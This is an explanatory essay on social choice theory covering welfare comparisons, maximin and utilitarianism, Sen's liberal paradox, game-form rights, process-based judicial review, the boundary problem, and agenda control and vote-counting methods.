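This is because comparing two of C's gains requires at least three states, and independence allows the method to use people's utilities in only two at a time. Suppose C's utilities in two states are 25 and 15. Dividing by 10 and subtracting 1.5 turns them into 1 and 0, while multiplying by 1,000 and subtracting 15,000 turns them into 10,000 and 0. The only information left is that C prefers the first state, which C's ballot already recorded. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) therefore argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem is to use richer information about well-being, including comparisons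 between people.

### Comparing levels

If we can compare levels of welfare between people but not gains and losses, we can say that C is worse off than A, but not whether C's loss outweighs A's gain, because stretching the common scale can make either look larger. A method that uses only this information, satisfies Arrow's other conditions and treats people symmetrically must judge every state by the welfare of whoever occupies one fixed position in the order from worst off to best off.

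Nothing so far requires the position to be the lowest. Assume that A, B and C would be equally well off with the same number of units. The worst-off person has 25 units under present holdings, 15 after the regressive transfer and 30 after the progressive one. A method that follows the worst off therefore ranks the progressive transfer first and the regressive one last. But the person in the middle has 35, 40 and 30 units in the same three cases, so a method that follows the middle position ranks the regressive transfer first.

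To exclude that method, we must also require that people with lower welfare count for at least as much as people with higher welfare. Roberts credits Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick with showing that this requirement leads to maximin, the rule that ranks states by the welfare of the worst-off person. Maximin is associated with Rawls, though he measured people's positions by their resources. If we can compare people's welfare levels, we can favour C, but somebody still has to decide that the worst off deserve priority.

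Maximin can also be too strict. Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, objected that it never allows a small loss to the worst off for the sake of a large reduction in inequality elsewhere. For example, a move from (79, 11, 10) to (49, 42, 9) takes 30 units from the richest person and one from the poorest, and gives all 31 to the person in between. Maximin rejects this move because 9 is less than 10. A lexicographic version rejects it too, because it considers the second worst off only when the worst off are tied.

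### Comparing gains

Suppose instead that we can compare the size of different people's gains and losses, but not how well off they are. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that Arrow's other conditions then leave only methods that rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the method must also treat people symmetrically, the weights are equal and the method is utilitarianism, which approves a change whenever the total gain exceeds the total loss.

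If every unit adds the same welfare whoever receives it, total welfare is 100 in all three divisions, so a utilitarian is indifferent between them. But an extra unit probably matters less to someone who already has many. A simple way to represent this is to make each person's welfare the square root of their units. The regressive transfer then raises A's welfare by 0.38 and B's by 0.41 but lowers C's by 1.13, so the total falls. The progressive transfer lowers A's welfare by 0.85 but raises B's by 0.41 and C's by 0.48, so the total rises slightly.

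The following table shows the results of these methods, with one further case in which C is ill and gets only half as much welfare as the others from any given holding:

| Measure | Present holdings | Regressive transfer | Progressive transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of the worst off | 25 | 15 | 30 |
| Units of the person in the middle | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| Sum of square roots | 17.24 | 16.91 | 17.28 |
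| Same sum, with C's welfare halved | 14.74 | 14.97 | 14.54 |

In the last row, utilitarianism approves taking from the poorest. C's illness makes C worse off at every level of income, but it also means C gets less welfare from each unit, and only the second effect changes the sum. The best division on these assumptions would give A and B about 44 units each and C about 11. In his 1974 article, Sen treats this as a violation of what he called the Weak Equity Axiom, which requires that if one person is worse off than another whenever they have the same income, the best division must not give the first person less. When C is ill, utilitarianism recommends the same transfer as majority rule, even though it compares gains.

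Sen concluded that Rawls and the utilitarians each used half of the relevant information. A utilitarian transfers income from one person to another if the recipient gains more than the giver loses. Someone who follows Rawls's maximin rule transfers it if the recipient is the worst-off person and gains anything at all. In ordinary moral judgement we usually care both about how much each person gains or loses and about who is worse off.

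A utilitarian also can't always judge a transfer by ranking people's gains and losses by size. In the square-root example, C loses more from the regressive transfer than either A or B gains, but the ranking doesn't determine whether C loses more than A and B gain together. Roberts proved that if a method may use only the order of people's gains and losses between the two states under comparison, the only way to meet Arrow's other conditions is to give equal weight to two people and no weight to anyone else.

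The missing measurement can come from a third state, in which A moves beyond 45 units and makes a further gain as large as B's. On the square-root assumption, A would need a total of about 50.6 units. A's move from 40 to 50.6 units is then worth as much as the gains of A and B combined, and we can compare it directly with C's loss. But this uses a state that nobody has proposed. Roberts notes that the standard utilitarian results depend on such information, even though they formally satisfy independence.

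### What full comparability leaves out

Arrow's impossibility disappears once we can compare both levels and gains in welfare. Sen reports that comparing levels alone is enough, and with both kinds of comparison a method can respond to inequality as well as to the total. But Roberts thinks economists have overestimated how much freedom this gives them.

His main example has two people, with welfare levels in brackets. Suppose a method judges (10, 10) and (8, 14) equally good. Halving every number gives (5, 5) and (4, 7), and then adding 5 to every number gives (10, 10) and (9, 12). Full comparability permits both changes, so the method must judge these equally good too. Doubling the original numbers and subtracting 10 gives (10, 10) and (6, 18), which must also be equally good.

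In all three pairs, one person gains exactly twice what the other loses. If the method allows this rate of exchange for a small departure from equality, it must allow the same rate for a large one. Many people who dislike inequality would want a method that allows mild inequality but becomes stricter as the gap widens, and this method cannot do that. Maximin avoids the problem only because it never allows any loss to the worst off, and utilitarianism only because it gives no weight to inequality of welfare.

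A method restricted to full comparability also cannot respond to whether everyone is destitute or everyone is rich, since adding the same amount to everybody's welfare must not change its ranking. This matters for C because the method can take into account that C has 15 units when the others have 40 and 45, but not whether 15 units are enough to live on. For that, it needs a fixed point on the scale, such as the level of welfare at which people can barely survive. Roberts calls this an independent yardstick, and comparing people with each other doesn't supply one.

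A method can also work with less information than full comparability provides. Sen developed a theory of partial comparability for cases in which we know only roughly how people's scales of welfare relate. In the square-root example, suppose we know only that nobody's scale is less than four fifths of anyone else's. On the assumption least favourable to C, C loses 0.90 from the regressive transfer, while A and B gain 0.79 between them. The transfer therefore lowers total welfare on every permitted scale, so we can reject it without knowing the exact scales.

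The progressive transfer, from A to B and C, is harder to judge. If all three scales are equal, it raises the total. If B's and C's scales are four fifths of A's, A loses 0.85 while B and C together gain only 0.71, so the total falls. Sen's approach therefore leaves the distributions before and after the transfer unranked. Rough comparisons are enough here to rule out taking from C, but not to approve taking from A.

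### Fairness without comparing welfare

Fleurbaey rejects the view that fair rules depend on comparing people's welfare. To apply his envy-free test to the apples and oranges, we needed to know whether either Ann or Bob preferred the other's basket, but not which one was happier.

Only an equal split of the 100 units passes that test, because everyone wants more units and so anyone with fewer envies anyone with more. Both transfers fail it, so the test alone does not rank the regressive transfer below the progressive one, but a measure of inequality such as the Gini coefficient does. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same income and rises as incomes become more unequal. It is 0.10 for present holdings, 0.20 after the regressive transfer and 0.07 after the progressive one. Sen pointed out in 1974 that this measure requires no comparisons of welfare, because we calculate it from incomes.

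Incomes can mislead when people's needs differ, but we can again use each person's own preferences to adjust for this. Suppose C, who is ill and has 25 units, would find 15 units with good health exactly as good. We can then record C's position as 15, using only C's preferences about C's own life, and compare it with 40 for A, who is healthy. Roberts calls this a money-metric utility. It requires a benchmark, here good health, and information about how people rank states that are not up for decision.

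*Informational Requirements for Social Choice in Economic Environments* finds that a method for ranking all the ways to divide several commodities needs information about a good portion of people's indifference surfaces, the sets of baskets that each person finds equally good. This is far more information than any ballot collects.

Fleurbaey's position is a convincing objection to the claim that fairness *must* involve comparing welfare. We can condemn the regressive transfer without knowing how A, B and C feel. But we still compare people, because we compare C's 25 units, or their equivalent in good health, with A's 40. As with the fruit, the method is also no longer neutral. Choosing the benchmark is a substantive decision, since C's position might look different if we measured it against another state of health.

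Sen would not object to most of this. He thinks we can compare people's incomes, primary goods (Rawls's term for general-purpose resources), or capabilities (their real opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value) instead of their mental states. Sen prefers capabilities because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. For example, someone who needs expensive kidney dialysis may be badly deprived even with an income well above the poverty line.

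He also gives evidence that people's own reports can understate their deprivation. In a survey of Bengal in 1944, after the famine, widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", while many widowers did. People in the Indian states with the worst health care and schooling typically report the least illness, and people in the best-provided states, such as Kerala, report the most. If we judged C's position by C's complaints, we might underestimate how badly off C is. This is a reason to look at C's actual living conditions, whichever side one takes in the dispute between Sen and Fleurbaey.

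### When the comparisons are themselves opinions

A, B and C may disagree about who is worst off. If such comparisons are only opinions, the group must combine them somehow, which is another problem of social choice.

Suppose each of them ranks the three by need. A's order is A, B, C; B's is B, C, A; and C's is C, A, B. These rankings follow the same pattern as the ones that produced the majority cycle over the three rules, so a majority vote on need produces a cycle too. The group wanted comparisons of need to escape the first cycle, and now it has a second. Adding a ranking of whose judgement of need to trust would only raise the same problem again.

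Sen accepts that the problem arises if comparisons are entirely matters of opinion or value, and notes that Roberts investigated it in detail in 1995. But if some people really are more miserable than others, the statements of A, B and C are evidence about a fact, and we can check them. We should then judge them by the standards we use for finding out what is true, which need not give every opinion equal weight. A's claim to be the neediest of the three carries little weight if A is healthy and well fed.

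Economists have tried several ways of comparing people's well-being. Some infer it from how households spend their money, some look for regularities in answers to questionnaires, and others observe living conditions directly, as in a long series of Scandinavian studies. Sen concedes that each method is easy to criticize. Still, researchers can use these methods, rather than a vote, to establish that C is ill or short of food.

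They cannot establish everything the group needs. Hunger and illness are facts that a household survey can record, but the survey cannot show how much C's hunger should count against B's long hours. So the regress stops for some comparisons and continues for others. It is least troubling when deprivation is severe, where the evidence is clearest and rough comparisons are often enough.

### Do the voters have to be selfish?

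A and B supported the regressive transfer because each wanted 5 more units. That result depends heavily on the assumption that people care only about their own share. Suppose instead that each person judges an outcome by their own holding plus some multiple of the smallest holding in the group, to represent concern for the poorest. The regressive transfer gives B 5 units and lowers the smallest holding by 10. If B values a unit for the poorest at more than half a unit of B's own, B votes against the transfer with C, and their two votes defeat it however A votes.

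The progressive transfer still passes under these assumptions, because B and C support it on both counts. So one voter's fairly modest concern for C is enough for majority rule to reject one transfer and approve the other. The method is as neutral as before, but it gives different results because B's vote now depends on C's poverty.

Many real voters seem to resemble this version of B. Mulligan's evidence was that citizens mostly vote for what they believe is good for the country. Sen adds that when people organise in parties, bargain over complex programmes and care about equity, majority rule can produce more consistent decisions. In an essay in *The Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, Sen associates the study of people's interests with Hume, Bentham and Mill, and the study of their moral judgements with Adam Smith and Kant. The selfish version of the example belongs to the first tradition.

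It can be hard to tell from people's behaviour which kind of voter they are. Gersbach and Pachl (2006), in *Cake Division by Majority Decision*, model three players who propose divisions of a cake in turn, then choose among the proposals by majority vote, or by lot if no proposal has a majority. In every equilibrium identified in the paper, the first player offers the entire cake to the second, and the second offers the entire cake to the first. The third player then proposes to share it with one of them and doesn't care which. Someone who saw only the first two offers might take both players for altruists, although each makes the offer that best serves their own interests. So a generous proposal in a laboratory experiment on dividing money would be weak evidence of concern for others unless the experiment ruled out strategic reasons for it.

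But unselfish voters do not always protect the poorest. The rule based on hours worked would give C only 20 units, because C worked fewer hours than A or B. Suppose A and B sincerely believe that people should receive what their work has earned, and that C's 25 units are too many. They would vote for the regressive transfer even if the units taken from C went to somebody outside the group. C would still lose by two votes to one, and could no longer complain that A and B had voted out of greed. C would have to argue that they are wrong about what people deserve, or that they have no right to vote on some of the 25 units.

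## Can rights be protected by a procedure that only counts preferences?

C's complaint that A and B have no right to vote on some of the 25 units is a familiar objection to majority rule. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from a milder version. If you prefer pink walls to white ones, and nothing else in society changes, you should have pink walls, even if most of your neighbours want them white. A right of this kind lets one person decide because of what the choice is about.

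Arrow's conditions leave no room for such rights, because a person with the final say over the colour of a single wall would have the final say over everything else too. The proof of that relies on independence and on a transitive collective ranking, but Sen proved that rights and preferences remain incompatible even if we give up both.

### One copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*

Sen's example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

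| | Likes best | Second | Likes least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would rather Prude had to read it.

Suppose each of them has the last word on his own reading. Prude decides between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, so the group must rank "nobody" above "Prude". Lewd decides between reading it himself and nobody reading it, so the group must rank "Lewd" above "nobody". Both men prefer Prude reading the book to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle puts "Prude" above "Lewd". The three rankings form a cycle, so whatever the group chooses, another option ranks above it.

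Sen's theorem generalises the example. No method can handle every possible list of rankings, satisfy the Pareto principle, give at least two people the final say over one pair of options each, and always leave some option that no other beats. This holds even if the two pairs have no option in common. Suppose one person has the final say between x and y, and another between z and w. If the first ranks the options w, x, y, z and the second ranks them y, z, w, x, then x beats y and z beats w because each person decides their own pair. But y beats z and w beats x because both people prefer them, so every option is beaten by another.

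A method that only counts preferences can pick a winner in this example. "Prude reads it" beats "Lewd reads it" by two votes to none, ties with "nobody reads it", and wins the Borda count with 3 points, against 2 for "nobody" and 1 for "Lewd". So the vote gives the book to the man who doesn't want to read it. If each man decided for himself whether to read it, Lewd would and Prude would not, but both men prefer the winner of the vote to that outcome.

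Comparing people's welfare helped with the two transfers, but Sen thought it "not much of a cure" for the conflict between rights and the Pareto principle. Suzumura (2007) disagrees in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, showing that the two are compatible if people may exercise their rights only within limits set by maximin. Under those limits, though, whether Lewd may read a novel can depend on how well off Prude is.

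Other critics accepted the proof but said that Sen had defined liberalism wrongly. In a 1971 reply, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen wrote that he had been afraid of disputes about definitions. But changing the definition does not reliably remove the paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit understands freedom as the absence of domination by others. List (2004) formalised this idea in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* and found that it leads to a version of the same paradox. According to the website Mapping Ignorance, Hun Chung has shown that the conflict can also survive when people describe the same events in different ways.

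The theorem does not determine which principle to give up. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (*Yale Law Journal*, 2000) contrasts Sen, who treated the conflict as a reason to doubt the Pareto principle, with the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who treated it as a reason not to let fairness or rights count against people's welfare.

### Leaving some preferences out of the count

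Sen doubted the Pareto principle because it counts preferences regardless of the motives behind them. In his example, Prude and Lewd agree that Prude should read the book rather than Lewd, but only because each has a preference about whether the other reads it.

In 1976 Sen proposed a repair, which Suzumura reconstructs. It starts by combining everyone's preferences about their own protected choices, which in the example ranks "Lewd" above "nobody" above "Prude". A person is a liberal, in Sen's sense, if he asks the group to count only those of his preferences that fit this combined ranking. If Lewd is a liberal, he still wishes that Prude would read the book, but he doesn't want that wish to count. The preference for Prude reading it instead of Lewd is then no longer counted as unanimous, and Lewd reads the book. Sen proved that the repair works if at least one person in the group is a liberal.

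This is an attractive description of tolerance, but it assumes a list of protected choices. Without the list, Lewd cannot tell which of his preferences are meddlesome. The rights on the list must also not conflict with one another, and Allan Gibbard showed in 1974 that the rights on some very natural lists do conflict.

Suppose two people each have the right to choose a white or a blue shirt, whatever the other wears. One is a conformist who wants the shirts to match, and the other is a nonconformist who wants them to differ. If both shirts are white, the nonconformist may change to blue. The conformist may then change to blue, the nonconformist back to white, and the conformist back to white. Each change gives one person what he wants in a matter that is his to decide, but together the changes form a cycle, even without assuming the Pareto principle.

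Gibbard's first remedy was to protect only unconditional preferences. Someone who prefers a white shirt whatever the other person wears is guaranteed his choice, but a conformist, whose preference depends on the other person's shirt, is not. This removes the cycle over shirts, but these weaker rights still conflict with the Pareto principle.

### Waiving a right

Gibbard therefore proposed that people can give up their rights. Karni, in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, describes the result as a system of alienable rights over social states. A person waives a right when using it would lead, through a series of other people's rights and unanimous preferences, to an outcome he likes no better than the one he was trying to avoid.

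Prude has a right not to read the book. If he uses that right, Lewd will read the book, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So Prude waives his right and reads the book. Lewd has no reason to waive his own right, since Prude reading the book is the outcome Lewd wants most. Prude's waiver removes the cycle without anyone overriding anyone else.

This may be unobjectionable as a bargain between two adults. But people ordinarily waive a right themselves, whereas Gibbard's method infers the waiver from their rankings. Prude might dislike the thought of Lewd reading the book and still refuse to trade his own peace of mind for control over another man's reading. Sen also pointed out that the bargain would be hard to enforce. Once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would prefer not to read it either, so somebody would have to check that he was reading it, which is the kind of policing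 the right was supposed to prevent.

Gibbard's solution also starts from an existing distribution of rights. Prude can trade away his right not to read only because he already has it, and the theory of waiving does not explain how he got it.

### Taking options off the ballot

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that Sen was wrong to treat rights as a way of ranking outcomes. When people exercise their rights, they fix some features of the world, and any collective ranking applies only to what remains. If Prude declines the book and Lewd takes it, nothing remains to vote on, so no cycle can arise.

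Both men would still have preferred that Prude read the book. Nozick's account therefore puts rights ahead of the Pareto principle rather than reconciling the two, and a defender of rights may be happy with that.

The harder problem is where to draw the limits. Nozick thought that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly, for example through voluntary exchange. If C acquired the 25 units this way, A and B may not vote to take 10 of them. But if A acquired 40 units this way, C's progressive transfer may not be put to a vote either. Someone who believes that everyone has a right to a decent minimum would forbid the regressive transfer but allow the progressive one. Both theories limit voting in the same way and differ only in which rights they protect, so the idea of a limit gives no reason to prefer either.

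### Rights as permitted actions

Several economists turned Nozick's suggestion into a formal theory using game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome that follows from each combination of actions, but not anyone's preferences. In this theory, a person has a right when they are free to choose among certain actions, whatever the outcome.

Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura argued in *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) that this is closer than Sen's condition to what we ordinarily mean by a right. In the shirt example, suppose neither person knows what the other will wear, and each chooses so as to avoid his worst outcome. The conformist's worst outcome is to wear white beside a blue shirt, so he picks blue. The nonconformist's worst outcome is two blue shirts, so he picks white. The conformist would have preferred two white shirts, which differ from the actual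 outcome only in the colour of his own. Sen's condition therefore counts his right as violated. Yet he chose his shirt freely and guessed wrong, so it's hard to see what right anyone has violated.

This is a good reason to prefer the game-form account as a description of liberty, but the outcome still depends on which game form we choose. Suppose Prude has first refusal of the book. He knows that Lewd will read it if he passes it on, so he reads it himself. If Lewd has first refusal instead, he knows that Prude would leave it unread, so Lewd reads it, although both men would have preferred Prude to. In both cases each man is free to read or decline on his turn. The outcome depends on who has first claim on the copy, which is a question of property. The conflict with the Pareto principle also remains. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, note that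 other economists have proved versions of Sen's theorem for game forms.

Their own example is a train compartment with one smoker and one non-smoker. The smoker wants to smoke, preferably after the other passenger has left. The non-smoker wants to stay in clean air but would rather leave than sit in smoke. If the railway company lets people smoke freely, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If smokers need permission, nobody smokes and both stay. Either rule can be written as a game form, so the company needs some further reason to choose between a right to smoke and a right to clean air. Sen made this point in a 1992 reply to Gaertner and his co-authors, warning readers not to be "too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'".

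Suzumura and Yoshihara suggest that society could choose the game form democratically. People would first judge whole arrangements, considering both the rights themselves and their results, and a method satisfying adapted versions of Arrow's conditions would combine those judgements. Everybody would then act within the chosen arrangement. They identify conditions under which such a method exists and selects a liberal arrangement. But they have to define "liberal" separately because, they say, the concept of a game form has very little to do with liberal rights. Without that restriction, a society that votes to grant a right to clean air could also vote to withhold it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks majorities should have that power, but this would not satisfy someone who wants rights to protect people against majorities.

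Peleg (1996), in *Effectivity Functions, Game Forms, Games, and Rights*, defines a constitution by a set of rights, their assignment to groups and the distribution of power that follows from the assignment. The distribution of power can be derived mathematically, but someone must first supply the rights.

### Can a court protect only the process?

American constitutional lawyers have had the same argument about real institutions. Judges can strike down laws that elected legislatures have passed, but if they do so because they dislike the laws, a few unelected people are imposing their values on everyone else. To avoid this, the legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges should protect the democratic process and otherwise leave its results alone, like a referee who intervenes when one team gains an unfair advantage but not because the wrong team has scored.

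Ely drew two tasks for the courts from a footnote in a 1938 Supreme Court decision. They should keep the channels of political change open, for instance by protecting political speech and the right to vote. They should also protect minorities when prejudice leads the majority to disregard their interests. He was strict about the limits of this role. In 1973 he had attacked *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that established a constitutional right to abortion, although he wrote that as a legislator he would have voted for a very similar law.

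Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, replied to Ely's book the same year in *The Puzzling Persistence of Process-Based Constitutional Theories*. He pointed out that much of the Constitution is openly substantive. It protects religious freedom and private property and abolishes slavery for reasons beyond improving elections. He also argued that nobody can say who should take part in a decision, or how, without a view of what people are owed and how important their interests are.

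Tribe's case against Ely is strongest on the protection of minorities. Ely knew that most people are hostile to burglars and that laws against burglary burden them. He thought such laws raised no suspicion because people obviously have good reason to protect their homes. Tribe answered that a judge needs a theory of which activities people have a right to engage in to distinguish laws that burden Catholics from laws that burden pickpockets, since the legislature may have followed identical procedures in both cases.

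The same difficulty arises if C, who voted, spoke and lost, asks a court to overturn the regressive transfer. If A and B only wanted more units, Ely's judge would probably treat the transfer as ordinary politics. If they despised people like C, the judge might intervene. If they sincerely believed that C had not worked enough, the judge would have to decide whether that was a reasonable view of desert or a prejudice about people like C. Ely's judge discounts votes cast out of prejudice much as Sen's liberal discounts his own preferences about other people's reading. In both cases, somebody must know which preferences to discount before the count can be fair.

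Ely's theory is more convincing about protecting the channels of political change. If A and B cancelled C's vote and then passed the transfer, a judge could restore the vote without any opinion on who should have the 10 units. The judge would rely on the value that each member should have an equal vote, but could do so impartially, as a referee can enforce the rules of football without wanting either team to win. Tribe's argument shows that process and substance are connected, but it does not show that a judge who protects voting must take a position on everything people vote about. This may be part of the appeal of process theories, whose persistence Michelman (2007) finds understandable in *The Not So Puzzling Persistence of the Futile Search*.

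However, having a vote is not enough to protect Lewd's freedom to read. Suppose a legislature bans *Lady Chatterley's Lover* after a free debate and a fair election. A judge could protect the book as a contribution to public argument. In 1959 the Supreme Court did something similar for a film of the novel, ruling that New York could not refuse it a licence on the ground that it presented adultery as sometimes acceptable. But Lewd wants to read what he likes at home, whether or not it affects how he votes. To protect that interest for its own sake, the judge has to hold that some choices belong to the individual, which a commitment to fair elections does not establish.

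### What the procedure has to borrow

The content borrowed from outside the vote can be fairly modest. A judge who protects Lewd's choice needs a view about who should decide what, but need not think that Lawrence was a good novelist or that reading him benefits anyone. Still, that view is part of the substance of the rules, because it permits some actions and forbids others. Holding another vote to decide which choices are private would not supply it.

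Nozick took this content from a theory of just ownership, and Gibbard took it from whatever rights people already hold. Ely took it from the text and structure of the Constitution, which has the advantage that anyone can read it and Americans adopted it by voting. But the electorates behind its ratification in the 1780s excluded enslaved people and almost all women. Ely's judges would therefore be learning what a fair process requires from a document adopted through a process they would have had to condemn.

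## What has to be decided before anyone votes?

Before anyone voted on ratifying the American Constitution, somebody had already decided who could take part. Every vote depends on earlier decisions like this one. Somebody must also decide what the ballots record, which options appear on them and how to count them.

*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) discusses most of these decisions under standing (whose views count), measurement (how to find out what those views are) and aggregation (how to combine them). Baum was criticising proposals for AI systems that would act on society's combined ethical views, particularly the hope that this would spare the designers from making ethical choices. But he notes that every social choice involves the same decisions. A vote can reconsider them, but only under rules that somebody has already set. For example, women in the United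 States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

### Who votes

Suppose four people who hold nothing ask for a share of the 100 units that A, B and C hold, and someone proposes an equal split among all seven, or about 14 units each. The proposal loses unanimously if only A, B and C vote, but passes four to three if all seven vote.

The question of who should belong to the voting group is called the boundary problem. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that almost all the great political philosophers had neglected it. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius 2004) illustrates it with Northern Ireland. An old-style unionist may think a referendum of the whole United Kingdom would settle the region's future, while an Irish nationalist regards those boundaries as a kind of international gerrymandering. Both can be dedicated democrats, but another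 referendum will not settle their dispute, because they disagree about who should vote in it. Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory cannot resolve such disputes, because democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and the group has to be defined first.

Letting existing borders determine who votes can exclude the people a decision would harm. Arrhenius imagines an American referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from a test over Nevada would kill Americans, while fallout from a test near the southern border would drift into Mexico and kill Mexicans. The Americans vote overwhelmingly for the border site. If a state's own citizens are the right electorate for its decisions, then there was nothing wrong with this vote.

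The usual answer to who should get a vote is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. Dahl endorsed a version of it, though he and Whelan saw that it would require a different electorate for every decision. Arrhenius replies that the principle can still be an ideal for judging practical arrangements, much as a utilitarian can follow rules of thumb instead of calculating the consequences of every act.

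This answers the practical objection, but the ideal now depends on a view about people's interests, as Arrhenius accepts. On his account, Icelanders should not vote on the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, but they do have a stake in whether Waco's teachers use a hair spray that damages the ozone layer. The four newcomers are a harder case, because whether A, B and C wrong them by keeping the units to themselves depends on whether the newcomers had any claim to the units, which is part of the dispute.

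The political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that the principle of giving a vote to everyone a decision affects risks being circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, which depends on who votes. He avoided the circle by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

Even a worldwide vote would leave people out. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and Baum notes that excluding children can skew the result, since younger people tend, for example, to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. People not yet born cannot vote. A proxy could vote for them, but someone would have to choose the proxy and decide how many votes the proxy gets. If future people greatly outnumber us and each person counts equally, the proxy would outvote everyone alive.

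### What the ballots record

The same people can also produce different results depending on whether they vote according to their interests or their opinions. For example, the majority cycle over the three division rules disappeared once C voted for what seemed fair.

Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. Someone who records her driving will conclude that she prefers speed, while someone who asks her how people ought to drive will conclude that she prefers to save energy. Either could claim to have found her real view, and the two views would lead to different speed limits.

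He also cites a review of 41 studies that estimated how people weigh present benefits against future ones. Their estimates of the annual discount rate ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent, a benefit of 100 in ten years counts as about 186 today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Some of the variation arose because the studies asked about different things, such as money and health, but Baum thinks much of it comes from differences in method. A legislature that wanted its pollution laws to reflect citizens' concern for the future could therefore justify very different laws, depending on which study it used.

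Some writers would prefer to record what people would want after careful thought. Baum's counterexample is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reflection that it is wrong to have children and that humanity should die out. Baum thinks that whatever Benatar believed beforehand was probably better. One case can't show that reflection usually makes opinions worse, and Benatar would deny that it did so here. But if we choose between first thoughts and considered judgements by which give better results, we are already using an ethical standard of our own, which the designers hoped to avoid.

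### What is on the ballot

Whoever writes the ballot decides whether people vote on issues separately or in packages. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) describes five voters and three yes-or-no issues. Two voters want "yes" on everything. The other three each want "yes" on only one issue, a different one for each voter. If the group votes on one issue at a time, "yes" wins all three votes by three to two. If the group instead chooses between a party that promises "yes" on everything and a party that promises "no" on everything, the second party wins by three to two and reverses all three results, because three of the five voters agree with it on two issues out of three.

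The person who chooses the options can have even more influence when they vary along several dimensions. Suppose A, B and C are setting a town's budget. A wants no change from last year, B wants 10 million more for parks, and C wants 10 million more for police. We can plot each proposal as a point, with the change in parks spending first and the change in police spending second, and assume that everyone votes for whichever proposal lies closer to their own favourite. Someone who knows all this can put the following proposals to the vote, each against the winner of the previous vote:

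| Proposal (parks, police) | Distance from A's favourite | From B's | From C's | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Starting point |
| (6, 6) | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | B and C |
| (6, −5) | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | A and B |
| (14, 4) | 14.6 | 5.7 | 15.2 | B and C |
| (−13, 4) | 13.6 | 23.3 | 14.3 | A and C |

After four majority votes, the town cuts 13 million from parks, although all three people preferred the starting point.

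McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved more generally that when options vary along two or more dimensions, there is almost never a proposal that no other can beat. Without one, a series of majority votes can lead from any proposal to any other. His proof assumed, as the budget example does, that people judge proposals by their distance from their own ideal. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to much more varied preferences and confirmed that the votes can end at a proposal everyone likes less than some other.

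This shows what an agenda-setter could do in favourable conditions. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists some of those conditions. The agenda-setter must know everyone's preferences, voters must support whichever option they prefer at each step without thinking ahead, and there must be no limit on the number of proposals or how far apart they are. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo into the last vote. If the town did this and (3, 3) were the status quo, (−13, 4) would lose to it by three votes to none.

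If the agenda-setter has to announce the whole agenda in advance, farsighted voters can protect themselves. One option covers another if it beats the other and also beats everything the other beats. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that farsighted voters never end up with an option that the status quo covers. Since everyone prefers (3, 3) to (−13, 4), the first covers the second, so farsighted voters won't end up at (−13, 4) if (3, 3) is the status quo.

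Geometry also limits the agenda-setter. A median line has no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side, and the "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line. A single vote can move the outcome further from the yolk's centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. In the budget example the radius is about 2.9 million, so each vote can move the outcome up to 5.9 million outwards. When the yolk is small, it takes far more successive votes to reach an extreme proposal, and the outcome often swings wildly from one side to the other along the way. Feld and colleagues therefore expect most results to lie near the centre.

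These limits matter less to someone who makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Voters can only say yes or no, so that person can choose the proposal they like best among those that would beat the status quo.

### How to count the ballots

Suppose everyone agrees on the voters, the ballots and the options. Nine people rank three options, a, b and c:

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
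|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 3 | c | b | a |
| 2 | b | c | a |

Plurality voting selects a, which has four first places. A runoff eliminates b, and c then beats a by five votes to four. The Borda count, again with 2, 1 and 0 points, gives b 11 and the others 8 each, so b wins.

Option b beats each of the others in a straight vote, by five to four against a and six to three against c, so a majority cycle can't explain why the three methods disagree. All three are neutral, treat the voters alike and use the same nine ballots. They disagree because plurality voting favours the option with the largest group of keen supporters, even if most people put it last, while the Borda count favours b because nobody puts it last. A town choosing one of several festivals might reasonably care most about enthusiasm. When choosing a rule that everybody must live under, it might care more about avoiding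 what many people strongly dislike, although the ballots don't record how strong the dislike is.

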